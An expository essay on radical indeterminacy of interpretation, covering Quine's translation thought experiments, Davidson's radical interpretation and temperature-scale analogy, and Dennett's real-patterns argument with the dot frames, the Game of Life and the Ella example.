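# Radical indeterminacy of interpretation: can two equally good theories of a mind disagree on crucial cases?

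## Reading beliefs and desires off behaviour

To interpret a person, in the sense used here, is to attribute beliefs, desires and other attitudes to her in order to explain and predict what she does. Radical indeterminacy of interpretation is the thesis in the philosophy of mind that two interpretations of one person can be equally good and still disagree on something that matters, while no fact, known or unknown, makes either of them the right one.

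Two observers can predict a person's behaviour equally well overall and still disagree about what she wants and what she will do next. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that there has to be a truth about what she wants that one observer has grasped and the other has missed, even when they disagree about whether she will kill herself. Suppose that two friends have known Marta for twenty years and have been right about her roughly equally often, on small things and large ones. A firm abroad has offered her a job, and she must answer by Friday. One friend expects her to accept, because he thinks she has wanted to get away for years and has stayed only out of a duty to her parents that she now feels less. The other expects her to decline, because he thinks she likes her life as it is and talks about leaving because she enjoys the talk. Once Marta answers,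 most people would say, contrary to Dennett, that the friend who predicted correctly understood her better, and that even on Thursday there was a truth about what she wanted which he had grasped and his friend had missed.

### Why one action fits many states of mind

A woman takes an umbrella as she leaves the house. She may expect rain and want to stay dry, expect sun and want shade, or have no view about the weather and want to return the umbrella to the neighbour who lent it. An observer who knew either what weather she expected or what she wanted could work out the other, but he couldn't work out either from the action alone.

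The same trade-off holds for degrees of belief and strengths of desire. Let *p* be the probability she gives to rain, *v* the value she places on staying dry if it does rain, and *c* the nuisance of carrying an umbrella. If she weighs expected benefit against cost, she takes the umbrella when

*p* × *v* > *c*.

If *c* is 1, a woman who thinks rain likely (*p* = 0.8) and mildly dislikes getting wet (*v* = 2) will take an umbrella, because the product of *p* and *v* is 1.6. A woman who thinks rain unlikely (*p* = 0.1) and dreads getting wet (*v* = 16) will take one too, because her product is also 1.6. From either woman's choice, an observer can infer that the product is greater than 1, but not what *p* and *v* are. He could try to measure *p* separately by offering her a bet on rain, but whether she accepts will also depend on how much she cares about the money and whether she likes gambling.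 The bet gives him a second equation and at least one new unknown. In practice he will assume that she cares about money much as other people do. That is usually safe, but it is an assumption about her desires that he did not get from watching her take umbrellas.

If observers could attribute any beliefs and desires they liked, they could make sense of anything. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave the example of attributing to the lectern in the room where he was speaking the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett objected that he already knew what the lectern would do and had chosen the attitudes to fit, so attributing them gave him no new predictive power. Attributions to people need similar constraints. Each has to fit with the others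 and with what the person has had a chance to learn, and together they have to yield predictions that the observer could not easily have made without them.

Asking her helps enormously if they share a language, but her answer is also behaviour, and what it reveals depends on what her words mean. A person says "it will rain" partly because of what she believes and partly because of what she means by "rain".

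### Translation, interpretation and the intentional stance

W. V. O. Quine approached the problem through language. In his thought experiment of radical translation, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a translator meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". Once she thinks she has found the speaker's words for yes and no, she tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" when another rabbit appears, and again when an owl does. Her evidence is the speaker's dispositions to assent to or dissent from sentences in observable circumstances, and she uses it to build a manual that pairs his sentences with hers. Quine also gave her a version of the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should make a person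 come out largely rational and largely right about the world. If her manual has the speaker uttering one silly falsehood after another, she should first suspect that the manual is wrong. Quine meant this as practical advice for choosing a manual that makes conversation run smoothly, and did not think it made the chosen manual the correct one.

Donald Davidson, Quine's student, set the interpreter a larger task, which he called radical interpretation. It means working out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. His interpreter wants to know what the speaker believes and to have a theory that gives the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. Davidson restricted the evidence in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974). It cannot include detailed information about the speaker's beliefs and intentions, since anyone who had that information would already have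 done much of the interpreting. The interpreter may know only which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. For example, he may notice that a German speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. But holding a sentence true is, in Davidson's phrase, a "vector of two forces", the meaning of the sentence and the speaker's beliefs, and the interpreter knows neither. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he gets around this by applying the principle of charity. He assumes that the speaker reasons in accordance with logic and believes what he himself would believe in the same position. With the beliefs provisionally fixed, he can work out the meanings, and then go back and correct the beliefs. Sometimes this will mean attributing an error. If a man in poor light looks at a wax pear and utters his usual word for pears, it makes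 better sense to credit him with a false belief than with a special word for wax fruit. Davidson thought interpretation required charity, because a creature whose behaviour showed too little consistency would have no thoughts to interpret.

Dennett's intentional stance is a strategy for predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. One can also predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, or from what its makers designed it to do, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. In *True Believers*, Dennett describes how the intentional stance works. The observer uses what he knows of the agent's situation and history to work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purposes, and then what it ought to want. He predicts that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes. Dennett imagined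 a Mrs Gardner who answers the telephone, learns that the caller is coming home early with the boss, and asks for a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian who could calculate the motion of every particle might reach the same prediction, but he would have to work through each near-collision on the road.

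An observer who takes the intentional stance applies charity by attributing to an agent the beliefs and desires it ought to have. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the case requires. The agent is assumed to know the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. A man who watched someone load a gun, for example, will have trouble persuading anybody that he did not know it was loaded. Attributing a false belief, or a strange or self-destructive desire, requires a special explanation. But the rules for belief and the rules for desire depend on each other. Which truths are relevant to an agent depends on what it wants, and the observer works out many of its wants from what it believes will do it good. The umbrella problem therefore recurs within the method, which narrows the choice of belief and desire but is not guaranteed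 to narrow it to one pair.

On Dennett's account, to believe something is to be a system whose best, or most predictive, interpretation includes that belief. If two interpretations tie for best and only one includes the belief, the account doesn't settle whether the system has it. Dennett saw this in 1981. He allowed that two rival schemes might be about equally good for one person and better than any others, but he called radically different interpretations with equal warrant "practically negligible" for human beings.

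### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

A tie between two theories can be a case of underdetermination or of indeterminacy. In underdetermination, the evidence fits more than one theory, though one of them may still be true. Suppose a patient's fever and cough fit two different viruses equally well. She has one of them, whether or not anyone runs the laboratory test that would show which. In indeterminacy, no fact makes one of the rival theories the right one. *True Believers* uses the example of an audio amplifier that has partly melted. Two engineers might examine every lump of fused metal, agree about all of it, and still draw different wiring diagrams. Further inspection may not help them, because the amplifier may no longer have a wiring that one diagram gets right.

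Everyone grants that attributions of belief are underdetermined by evidence. Seeing someone carry an umbrella one morning, for example, settles very little about what they believe. The dispute is over whether these attributions are ever indeterminate as well. Noam Chomsky put the natural objection to Quine in 1968. Evidence always leaves room for rival theories, even in physics, yet nobody concludes that there is no fact about tables and trees, so Chomsky saw no reason to treat translation differently. Quine answered that Chomsky had missed the distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy. Even if we choose a complete theory of nature and treat every physical truth in it as settled, two translators who accept that theory can still translate the same speaker differently, and nothing in the theory determines who is right. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Quine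 needed physicalism to complete this argument. On his view, if the physical facts do not fix what a speaker means, there is no fact about what the speaker means.

David Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, and the causal dependences among the facts. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) restates the task as starting from Karl as a physical system and solving for his beliefs, desires and meanings. If this interpreter still had to choose between interpretations, the reason would not be a lack of physical evidence. Quine's translator, by contrast, has only behaviour to go on. If two interpretations fit all of a person's behaviour, it does not follow that no fact decides between them. That conclusion also requires the premise that nothing outside behaviour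 could decide, which someone who thinks beliefs are structures in the brain will reject. Much of the disagreement about indeterminacy is over this premise.

### Rivals that predict alike and rivals that predict differently

Some rival interpretations agree on all behaviour and differ only in the attitudes they attribute. Dennett gives a mechanical example in a footnote to *Real Patterns*. Two people agree exactly about what a device will do in future, but each takes it to be a different Turing machine, that is, a computer following a different table of rules. Both think the device sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which of its actions are errors. Dennett said there is no answer to the question of which machine it really is. The two women with umbrellas are another example, as long as observers see only whether they take one.

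Marta's friends, by contrast, have interpretations that have been equally accurate overall but lead to different predictions in some cases, including the job. Each friend expects some errors and treats them as noise, the part of her behaviour that his interpretation does not explain, but the friends make their errors on different occasions.

Arguments about rival interpretations that predict the same behaviour do not apply unchanged to rivals that predict different behaviour. No amount of observed behaviour could separate rivals of the first kind, so a defender of indeterminacy has to show that nothing besides behaviour counts. Observation repeatedly separates rivals of the second kind, so the defender has to explain why the friend who was right on Friday has not thereby shown that his is the true account. The defender also has to show that the two accounts could remain equally accurate overall,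 which is a claim about how a person's behaviour might go and cannot be established by reassigning beliefs and desires. Davidson offered reassurance by comparing rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record one temperature in different numbers. That comparison may well suit rivals that predict alike, but it is hard to see how it could suit Marta's friends, since no conversion table turns "she will accept" into "she will decline".

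Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct, and Davidson that rival interpretations capture the same facts in different ways. Dennett concluded that two interpretations could conflict even in their predictions, with nothing deeper to decide between them. Lewis, by contrast, thought that an interpreter who respected all the proper constraints would never have to choose between radically different interpretations. Those who expect something to decide between rival interpretations have looked to more behaviour, the greater simplicity of one interpretation, a better fit with brain science or some wider theory, and the person's own word.

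## Quine and Davidson on interpretations that fit all behaviour equally

In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1992) argued for indeterminacy by imagining two translators who work independently on an unknown language. Their manuals predict all the same behaviour from native speakers, including what they will say and which questions they will answer with yes, but each manual contains translations that the other translator would reject. Quine held that linguistic meaning includes nothing beyond what an observer can gather from overt behaviour in observable circumstances, and he concluded that neither manual is uniquely right.

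The thesis is about sentences, but it carries over to beliefs. Darmstadter (1974) set out the argument in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*. Suppose a speaker sincerely assents to a sentence S. One manual translates S as A and an equally good manual translates it as B, where A is true and B is false. If A correctly translates S, then the belief that S is the belief that A, and by the same reasoning it is also the belief that B. So the belief that A and the belief that B are the same belief, even though only A is true. Quine took this as a reason to think that our ordinary notion of belief is confused, though most people would take it as a reason to reject the thesis.

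### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

In Quine's best-known argument, a translator tests the word "Gavagai" and then translates it as "rabbit". A colleague proposes "undetached rabbit part" instead, meaning an ear, a foot or any other part still attached to a rabbit. Her test results fit both translations equally well, because anyone who sees a rabbit also sees an undetached part of one.

To find out whether "gavagai" refers to whole rabbits or to their parts, the linguist might question the speaker. In the test that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, she points to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems to refer to the whole rabbit, since an ear is not a foot. But she asked in the speaker's language, using an expression that she translates as "is the same as" and her colleague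 translates as "is part of the same rabbit as". On his translation, she asked whether the ear and the foot belong to one rabbit, so he expected a yes too. If she asks how many gavagai are in a field with three rabbits and the speaker says three, her colleague also has to reinterpret counting, so that the speaker is counting the rabbits the parts belong to. Quine thought that a translator had some freedom to make such changes to plurals, pronouns and the vocabulary of identity, as long as he made them together.

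*On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (Quine 1970) gives a real example from Japanese. A Japanese speaker who counts five oxen uses a numeral, a classifier for animals and a word for oxen. A grammarian can treat the numeral and classifier together as a form of "five" used only for animals, and translate the last word as "ox". Or she can treat the last word as a mass term like "cattle" and the classifier as "head of", which gives "five head of cattle". The two translations of the whole phrase are equivalent, but the last word refers to individual animals in the first and to a kind of stuff in the second.

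Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to devise better questions for the native speaker. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard answered that a determined translator could always adjust his manual to fit the new replies, even if he had to attribute very odd beliefs to the speaker. Quine was not much interested in whether some test would favour "rabbit". If one did, we could say either that the choice had never been open or that it had been open and we had found a practical reason for choosing. He thought it made no substantive difference which we said.

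Quine's rabbit example proves less than many readers supposed. "There's a rabbit" and "There's an undetached rabbit part" are true in exactly the same circumstances, so two translators who choose different versions still agree about when the speaker is right. They disagree about what a word inside the sentence refers to. Quine later called this indeterminacy of reference and described it as trivial and indisputable. His controversial thesis was that two translation manuals could also disagree about whole sentences, with each disagreement offset only by disagreements about other whole sentences.

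Choices about reference sometimes affect the truth of a sentence. In Gilbert Harman's example, mathematicians can define the number 5 as the set {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, following John von Neumann, or as the set {4}, following Ernst Zermelo. The sentence "3 is a member of 5" is true on von Neumann's definition and false on Zermelo's, though every sentence of ordinary arithmetic has the same truth value on both. But as Quine conceded, only someone who had already identified numbers with sets would think the sentence made sense.

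### Two theories for one speaker

Quine said that the "real ground" of his doctrine lay in physics. He thought that two physical theories could contradict each other and still fit every possible observation, including observations that nobody happens to make. *Pursuit of Truth* gives an example from Henri Poincaré. In theory A, space is infinite and rigid bodies keep their size as they move. In theory B, space is a finite sphere and bodies shrink uniformly as they move away from its centre. Rulers shrink too, so measurement does not reveal the shrinking.

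Suppose a translator who believes A sets out to translate a foreign physicist. She begins with his observation sentences, such as "It's raining", on which any competent speaker who is present will agree. She pairs each with a sentence of her own that she would assent to in the same circumstances. His theoretical sentences are harder because they are not tied to particular observable situations, so she has to guess how their words and constructions work. The main check on her guesses is whether the observation sentences they imply match up. But A and B have the same observable consequences, so if she can translate him as believing A, a colleague who also believes A may be able to translate him as believing B.

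Quine thought the two translations could come out about equally good, each slightly roundabout in different places, though he did not claim that this would always happen. One might be shorter and more direct, and then simplicity would favour it. Or both might need such tortuous rules that the translators would do better to credit the physicist with some third theory, or with no coherent theory. But if the two were equally good, showing the physicist new data would not help, since A and B fit all data equally well. Questioning him about his theory would not help either, because he would answer in his own language and each translator would interpret the answers by his or her own manual. The choice would then depend on which manual somebody happened to think of first.

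Quine denied that the physicist's real belief was a hidden fact that brain physiology might uncover. He could accept that every genuinely different mental state has its own physical mechanism, but he denied that we should expect a separate mechanism for every mental difference we can put into words.

This argument covers more or less of ordinary belief depending on how much of our theory of the world goes beyond the possible evidence. Quine thought that even claims about the ordinary traits of ordinary bodies go beyond it, but he did not require his readers to agree. A reader who thinks that only the most speculative physics does so has to accept indeterminacy only in the translation of that physics. For that reader, the argument does not yet show that it is indeterminate whether Marta wants to leave home.

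Quine also had no real pair of translation manuals as an example. He explained that the differences between two manuals would be spread across too much of a language for anyone to exhibit them, and that nobody was going to complete a radical translation of the same language twice. He relied on artificial examples, and thought the most plausible was Edwin Levy's, which uses measurement in non-standard geometries.

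### The objections of Chomsky and Kirk

The case of the foreign physicist makes it easier to assess Quine's answer to Chomsky, that translation stays open even after we have settled all the truths about nature. Both translators accept A, and they agree about the size of space and everything else in physics, but they still disagree about whether the physicist believes A. If Quine is right, their disagreement is additional to any uncertainty in physics.

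But Chomsky need not grant that the truths about nature leave open what the physicist believes. They include truths about his brain and how he learned his language, and some of these might settle the matter. Quine thought they could not, because he thought linguistics had to be behaviourist. He argued that each of us learns a language by observing what other people say and do and by having them correct us, and that a speaker who passes every public test has mastered the language, whatever goes on inside him. Quine agreed with critics who said that the indeterminacy thesis followed from his behaviourism, but not with those who said that it reduced his behaviourism to absurdity.

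Quine's argument from learning shows less than he needed. A child has only public evidence to learn from, but may still learn something that the evidence did not fix. Two children could hear the same sentences and form different rules, and there would then be a fact about which rule each had formed, even if their speech never revealed it. A defender of Chomsky can add that inborn structure makes most children form the same rules. In *Can Theoretical Underdetermination support the Indeterminacy of Translation?*, Sophie Allen (2010) doubts that this would be enough to remove indeterminacy, because the inborn structure would have to be rich enough to leave only one way of understanding each sentence, yet loose enough to allow for the differences between languages and all the misunderstandings within one.

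Quine offered the argument from physics to readers whom the rabbit example left unconvinced, so it needed to stand by itself. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Robert Kirk's objection, the argument either begs the question by assuming what the rabbit example was supposed to show, or fails to reach its conclusion. Since translators can justify their manuals only by matching observation sentences, they might never find out what the physicist believes. To conclude that there is nothing to find out, Quine has to add that these matches are all the facts about translation there are, and that they do not single out one manual. Anyone who accepts this has already accepted indeterminacy and does not need rival theories in physics to establish it.

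Kirk seems to be right. The physics illustrates what two translators might disagree about, but the conclusion comes from the premise that nothing besides behaviour could decide between them. Kirk had also published a counterexample to the step from underdetermined physics to indeterminate translation, and Allen notes that even Quine thought it worked.

Allen tries to save the thesis by openly combining the two arguments. On her account, Quine needed only the uncontroversial point that theories go beyond their evidence, and the rabbit example, which shows the same about the reference of words. He did not need conflicting theories that fit all possible evidence, which many philosophers doubt exist. She also thinks that Quine and Chomsky were partly at cross purposes, because "translation" can mean the activity of constructing a manual or the sentences the manual produces. Chomsky was defending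 the activity, which is an empirical inquiry like any other, while Quine's thesis was about the sentences. This explains why neither man convinced the other. The main disagreement remains, since someone who thinks that facts about a speaker's psychology determine what he means will still say that at most one of the translations is correct.

Quine was justified in distinguishing indeterminacy from underdetermination, and Chomsky was justified in asking why translation should be indeterminate rather than merely underdetermined. Quine's answer depends on a premise about meaning that isn't supported by either his "gavagai" example or the underdetermination of physical theory.

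Darmstadter raised a different doubt, about whether such rivals would still yield the same predictions once people used them. He assumed that we often predict people's behaviour by finding out which sentences they assent to and imagining what we would do if we assented to the same ones. One bilingual might learn to treat a foreign sentence S* as equivalent to the English sentence A, while another treats it as equivalent to a very different English sentence, B. When the first hears the second assent to S*, she infers that he would also assent to A. He may not, and she will then tend to mispredict his behaviour. Both would predict better with a shared manual, so Darmstadter expected bilinguals to converge on one, though he claimed only that this was somewhat probable.

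If Darmstadter is right, we should not expect to find two established manuals in use side by side. But this does not show that one of them was correct before the bilinguals converged. He himself says that they could have settled on either, and that until they did there was no "real" translation of S*. Quine conceded a similar point to Kirk, who had remarked that using one manual or the other might change how people spoke afterwards, for instance when they reported one another's beliefs. Quine replied that the two manuals would still fit equally well with how people had spoken before.

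### What the temperature scales have in common

Davidson agreed with Quine that every language has indefinitely many interpretations that are fundamentally different but equally correct, as Nimtz (2005) puts the thesis in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*. Davidson found this much less alarming than Quine did. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is as warm as a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The numbers differ because we can measure heat on different scales, but both are correct and there is still a fact about how warm the rooms are.

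Davidson thought that we use sentences to report beliefs in the same way that we use numbers to report temperatures. We use one of our own sentences to mark a person's position in a pattern of attitudes. The sentence need not be in her head, just as the number 20 is not in the air of a warm room. Quine came close to this view when he said that a cat can believe "A mouse is in there". The words belong to the person reporting the belief, and the cat understands none of them. If belief reports work this way, two interpreters might use different sentences to mark the same positions, and neither need be wrong. Davidson held that what is real is what the correct interpretations have in common.

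Two systems can describe the same thing even if alternating between them produces incoherent results. Quine called his translation manuals rivals partly because anyone who switched from one to the other between sentences would produce such results, but this doesn't show that the manuals disagree. A weather station that recorded Monday in Celsius and Tuesday in Fahrenheit would log a jump from 20 to 68 when the weather had not changed.

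With temperature, we can say exactly what the two systems share. The rule

*F* = 1.8 × *C* + 32

turns any Celsius reading into the Fahrenheit reading for the same temperature, and the reverse rule turns it back with nothing lost. Whatever stays the same under the rule is a feature of heat, and whatever changes is a feature of the scale. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice as large as a rise from 20 to 25. In Fahrenheit these are rises of 18 and 9 degrees, so the first is still twice the second. But a day at 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as a day at 10, because in Fahrenheit the readings are 68 and 50. Physicists can also describe what they are measuring without using either scale, for instance by saying that heat flows from the hotter of two bodies to the colder when they touch.

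For the comparison to be exact, then, Davidson would need a description of a person's attitudes that did not already favour one interpretation, and a rule for converting each interpretation into the other without losing anything in the description. The evidence he allowed his radical interpreter was a reasonable candidate for the description, since two interpreters can agree on which sentences the person holds true, and when, before either has said what those sentences mean.

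The conversion rule is harder to specify, and it is easy to choose one that preserves too little. In the example of the two women with umbrellas, dividing the probability of rain by 8 and multiplying the value of staying dry by 8 converts one woman's attitudes into the other's, and both still take their umbrellas. But they would accept different bets on rain, so the rule ignores a real difference between them. Decision theorists have proved exact conversion rules for numerical strengths of belief and desire under suitable axioms, but Davidson had no general formula for the contents of beliefs like the one for temperature.

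For indeterminacy of reference, there is an exact rule for constructing a rival interpretation. The rule pairs every body with its complement, meaning everything in the universe except that body. It then reinterprets "rabbit" as referring to complements of rabbits, "is white" as true of complements of white things, and so on for every other word. "That rabbit is white" then means that the complement of a particular rabbit is the complement of a white thing, which is true exactly when the rabbit is white. No sentence changes from true to false, and reversing the pairing recovers the original reading. Even "same" keeps its meaning, because no two bodies have the same complement. Quine preferred to describe theories related in this way as two ways of expressing one theory.

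Quine discusses an example of Gerald Massey's in which two translation manuals conflict on every sentence but are related by an exact rule. One manual translates the speaker's sentences at face value. The other translates each sentence as its negation, with "and" becoming "or" and "all" becoming "some", and his assertions count as denials. When he says "It is raining and it is cold", on the second manual he is denying that it is either not raining or not cold, which amounts to holding that it is both raining and cold. Quine complained that reversing assertion and denial was gratuitous. It is, but the example fits Davidson's view well because the speaker has the same beliefs about the weather on both manuals.

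There is also a rule of sorts for converting between the manuals Quine cared about most. He observed that anyone with two manuals could translate English into the foreign language by one and back into English by the other. This procedure turns each belief the first manual attributes into the one the second attributes, and it is consistent with all the facts about which foreign sentences the speaker holds true. But it can turn a true belief into a false one, whereas converting an accurate Celsius reading into Fahrenheit never makes it inaccurate. If A is the correct theory of space, the foreign physicist is right about the size of the universe on one manual and wrong about it on the other.

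Davidson had a way of dealing with contradictions of this kind, which Quine adopted for rival theories in physics. When one theory affirms a sentence that the other denies, we find the theoretical word responsible and spell it differently in each theory. If "space" in A and "space" in B are two different words, A and B no longer contradict each other, and an interpreter who attributes B to the physicist does not thereby attribute a mistake to him. But neither theory becomes translatable into the other, because B has the term "centre of space" and A has no equivalent. Quine compared such theories to two ways of finding the diameter of a solid sphere that nobody can get inside. One person grips the sphere in calipers, and another runs a tape round it and divides by pi. The comparison is imperfect, because dividing by pi converts one measurement into the other, and A and B have no such conversion.

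Without a conversion that preserves truth, Davidson can still say that only what the interpretations share is real, but he has to give up more. He would have to deny that the physicist has a view about whether space is finite, whereas denying that the number 20 is in the room loses nothing we need. That may be tolerable for one remote question in physics, but much less so for beliefs that people act on every day. Neither Quine nor Davidson produced a pair of interpretations that forces us to give up those everyday beliefs. Dennett rejected the comparison with temperature scales because he thought that equally good interpretations could disagree about what a person will do, as well as about what she believes.

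## Dennett on two good predictors that disagree

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett wanted to show that equally good interpretations of a mind could quite possibly conflict in their predictions, though he did not claim to have proved it. His reason was that a parallel claim was demonstrably true of some simpler things, and he began with printed dots.

### Nine hundred dots

Dennett used a computer program that prints ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, which makes five black squares with white squares between them. He named this pattern "bar code". He then produced six frames of it, A to F, varying only the amount of random noise, which made some dots print in the wrong colour. Frame D is almost perfect. In frames A and C a quarter of the dots are noise, and the squares are still easy to see. Frame F looks like random speckle.

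Dennett thought that an "indiscernible pattern" was close to a contradiction, because a pattern is by definition something that an observer could recognise. This counts against saying, as someone who knows how the program works might, that the bar code is present in F although nobody can see it. To make the idea of a pattern precise, Dennett borrowed a definition of randomness from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. A sender can always transmit a frame exactly by going through it dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, one for each dot. A series is random if no exact description of it is shorter than such a record. Frame D has a much shorter description, which states the rule and then lists the few dots that break it. In F, so many dots break the rule that a description of this kind would on average be slightly longer than 900 bits.

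With a noisy frame, a good deal depends on how the sender lists the exceptions. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, there are 225 exceptions. Giving the position of each takes about ten bits, so the list would need 2,250 bits, far more than the dot-by-dot record. A better code exploits the fact that exceptions are a known fraction of the dots. If that fraction is *e*, the shortest code for marking them needs on average about

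*H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂ (1 − *e*)

bits per dot. When *e* is 0.25, *H* is about 0.81, so the corrections for the whole frame take about 730 bits. The sender then saves something as long as she can state the rule in fewer than 170 bits, which she easily can. When *e* is 0.5, *H* is 1, the corrections take all 900 bits, and knowing the rule doesn't help her.

On Dennett's definition, a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anyone ever finds it. Dennett rules out a sender who transmits the single letter "F" and claims to have described the sixth frame in a few bits. Her code has to work for any frame she might be asked to send, and a code with a separate name for every possible arrangement of 900 dots needs names 900 bits long. An interpretation of a person has to pass a similar test. An observer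 who lists everything the person has done and attributes a separate desire to do each thing has not found a pattern in the person's behaviour.

The definition does not depend on what people notice. If the sender converted frame B into hexadecimal digits, with four dots to a digit, hardly anyone reading them would suspect a row of squares, because groups of four do not line up with runs of ten. The squares would still be there for a creature with different senses or interests to find. John Haugeland complained that Dennett was using two notions of pattern, one that depends on recognition and one that does not. Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, replied that the mathematical definition united them, because any sequence that is not mathematically random has a pattern that some observer could in principle recognise, even if the observer had to be the whole universe. By "recognise"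 he meant only telling things apart and reacting to them differently. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, criticised much else in Dennett's account but thought that this answered Haugeland's complaint.

The definition allows data to have more than one pattern. Two quite different rules might each shorten the description of a frame, and both would then count as real patterns. In *True Believers*, Dennett had already said that one imperfect pattern in a person's behaviour does not rule out another.

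### Two bettors with different patterns

People who find a pattern do not always care about the exceptions to it. Someone printing a frame may need every dot. Another person may want to know only that a frame is bar code with 25 per cent noise. For her purposes, frames A and C have the same pattern, although many of their dots differ. A third person may call both frames bar code and ignore the noise.

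Dennett imagines two bettors, Jones and Brown, who bet on the colour of the next dot in a series and accept that they will sometimes lose. Jones bets on the pattern Dennett calls bar code, knows roughly how often he will be wrong, and accepts only odds that allow for this. Brown has studied the dots that Jones dismisses as noise and found some regularity in them. His rule is much more complicated, but it is wrong only about 5 per cent of the time. Brown tells Jones that this supposed noise is really pattern, and that his own pattern is more real than Jones's. Jones replies that Brown has to work much harder, while he is getting just as rich with a cruder system because he can place more bets. If his pattern were an illusion, he says, he would be broke.

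Suppose Jones is wrong 25 per cent of the time and both men bet a dollar at even odds. In 100 bets, Jones can expect to win 75 dollars and lose 25, for a profit of 50, while Brown can expect a profit of 90. But if Brown's calculations take twice as long, Jones can place 200 bets in the time Brown places 100, and can expect to make 100 dollars to Brown's 90. Which rule is better depends on how much time they have and how costly their mistakes are. Dennett thought scientists make the same kind of choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

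The bettors are not free to see whatever patterns they like. Dennett contrasted them with astrologers, who also think they find an elaborate system of patterns in human affairs. He wrote that people have got rich by selling those patterns to others, but never by betting on them.

The story shows that two people can profit from different patterns in the same data. It does not show that they could have a disagreement that nothing settles, because Brown's pattern includes Jones's. Brown agrees that the dots mostly alternate in tens and has noticed something more. Jones could admit that Brown knows more about the dots and still prefer his own rule because it is convenient. For the case of Ella, Dennett needed two patterns where neither refines the other.

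### Noise in a world without chance

Dennett placed the Game of Life between the dots and the people. The game, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of square cells that are each either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid's whole future without error.

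Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A "glider" is a group of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid, changing shape as it goes. Mathematicians have proved that such parts could in principle form a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. William Poundstone, whose book Dennett drew on, estimated that a self-reproducing version would occupy about ten trillion cells. Someone could predict the computer's behaviour without knowing what it was, by applying the rule to every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps for each move. If they realised that it was playing chess, they could instead look for White's best move and predict that.

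The second observer would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might drift into the machine and break it. He would treat these failures as noise, although the rule that governs the cells is deterministic. What counts as noise therefore depends on the method of prediction, and someone using another method may be able to predict that noise.

Dennett thought that we make the same trade-off when we interpret one another, accepting some errors so that we can predict behaviour easily. If someone throws a brick at a man, we can easily predict that he will duck, but it would be hopeless to try to work this out from the light reaching his eyes and the chemistry of his nerves. Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs were structures in the brain, and Paul Churchland thought that they did not exist, but Dennett pointed out that both agreed with him about how well ordinary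 talk of beliefs predicts behaviour. Two interpreters who predict behaviour this way may make different errors.

### Ella, Brown and Jones

Brown and Jones now interpret a woman named Ella. Each has a detailed picture of her particular beliefs, desires and intentions. Dennett gives as examples that she wants to talk about football on Mondays and thinks she should bring her queen out early at chess. The two pictures have the same general shape, but they differ at some points because each man has idealised her differently. Brown expects Ella to decide to kill herself, and Jones does not.

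Dennett sorted Jones's and Brown's predictions by outcome. When they agree and are right, the result counts in favour of both. When they agree and are wrong, both accept the loss as noise. When they disagree, one may be right or, if Ella has more than two options, both may be wrong. If each man wins some of these disagreements, and neither can find anything in the results that would help him improve his theory, then in Dennett's view these "local triumphs" may give no ground for calling either account closer to the truth. An observer who looked only at a case Brown won would still think his theory was better than Jones's.

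A made-up record illustrates how this could happen. Suppose each man predicts 1,000 of Ella's choices, and each choice is between two options.

| Outcome | Number of choices | Brown | Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree and are right | 850 | right | right |
| They agree and are wrong | 50 | wrong | wrong |
| They disagree and Brown is right | 50 | right | wrong |
| They disagree and Jones is right | 50 | wrong | right |
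| Total correct | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

A record of Ella's 1,000 choices takes 1,000 bits, one for each choice. Each man is 90 per cent accurate, so he made 100 errors. Suppose either man's interpretation takes 100 bits to state. Correcting his errors takes about 469 bits, because *H*(0.1) is about 0.469 bits per choice, so each interpretation reproduces the full record in about 569 bits. On Dennett's definition, both men have found a real pattern, and the two patterns save the same number of bits. An observer who had both interpretations would know to be doubtful when they disagreed, but could then do no better than toss a coin.

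Suppose Ella kills herself, and this is one of the 50 disagreements that Brown wins. Dennett argued that this would not show that Brown understood her and Jones did not, though most people would conclude that it did. Brown has also made mistakes, such as wrongly predicting whether Ella would order steak or lobster, and he dismissed them as noise. If he was entitled to do that, Jones can dismiss his mistake about her death in the same way. Neither man has been wrong more often than he said in advance he would be. Evidence from Ella's last moments would no doubt favour Brown, but Dennett thought that it came from a level of detail that both men had chosen to ignore.

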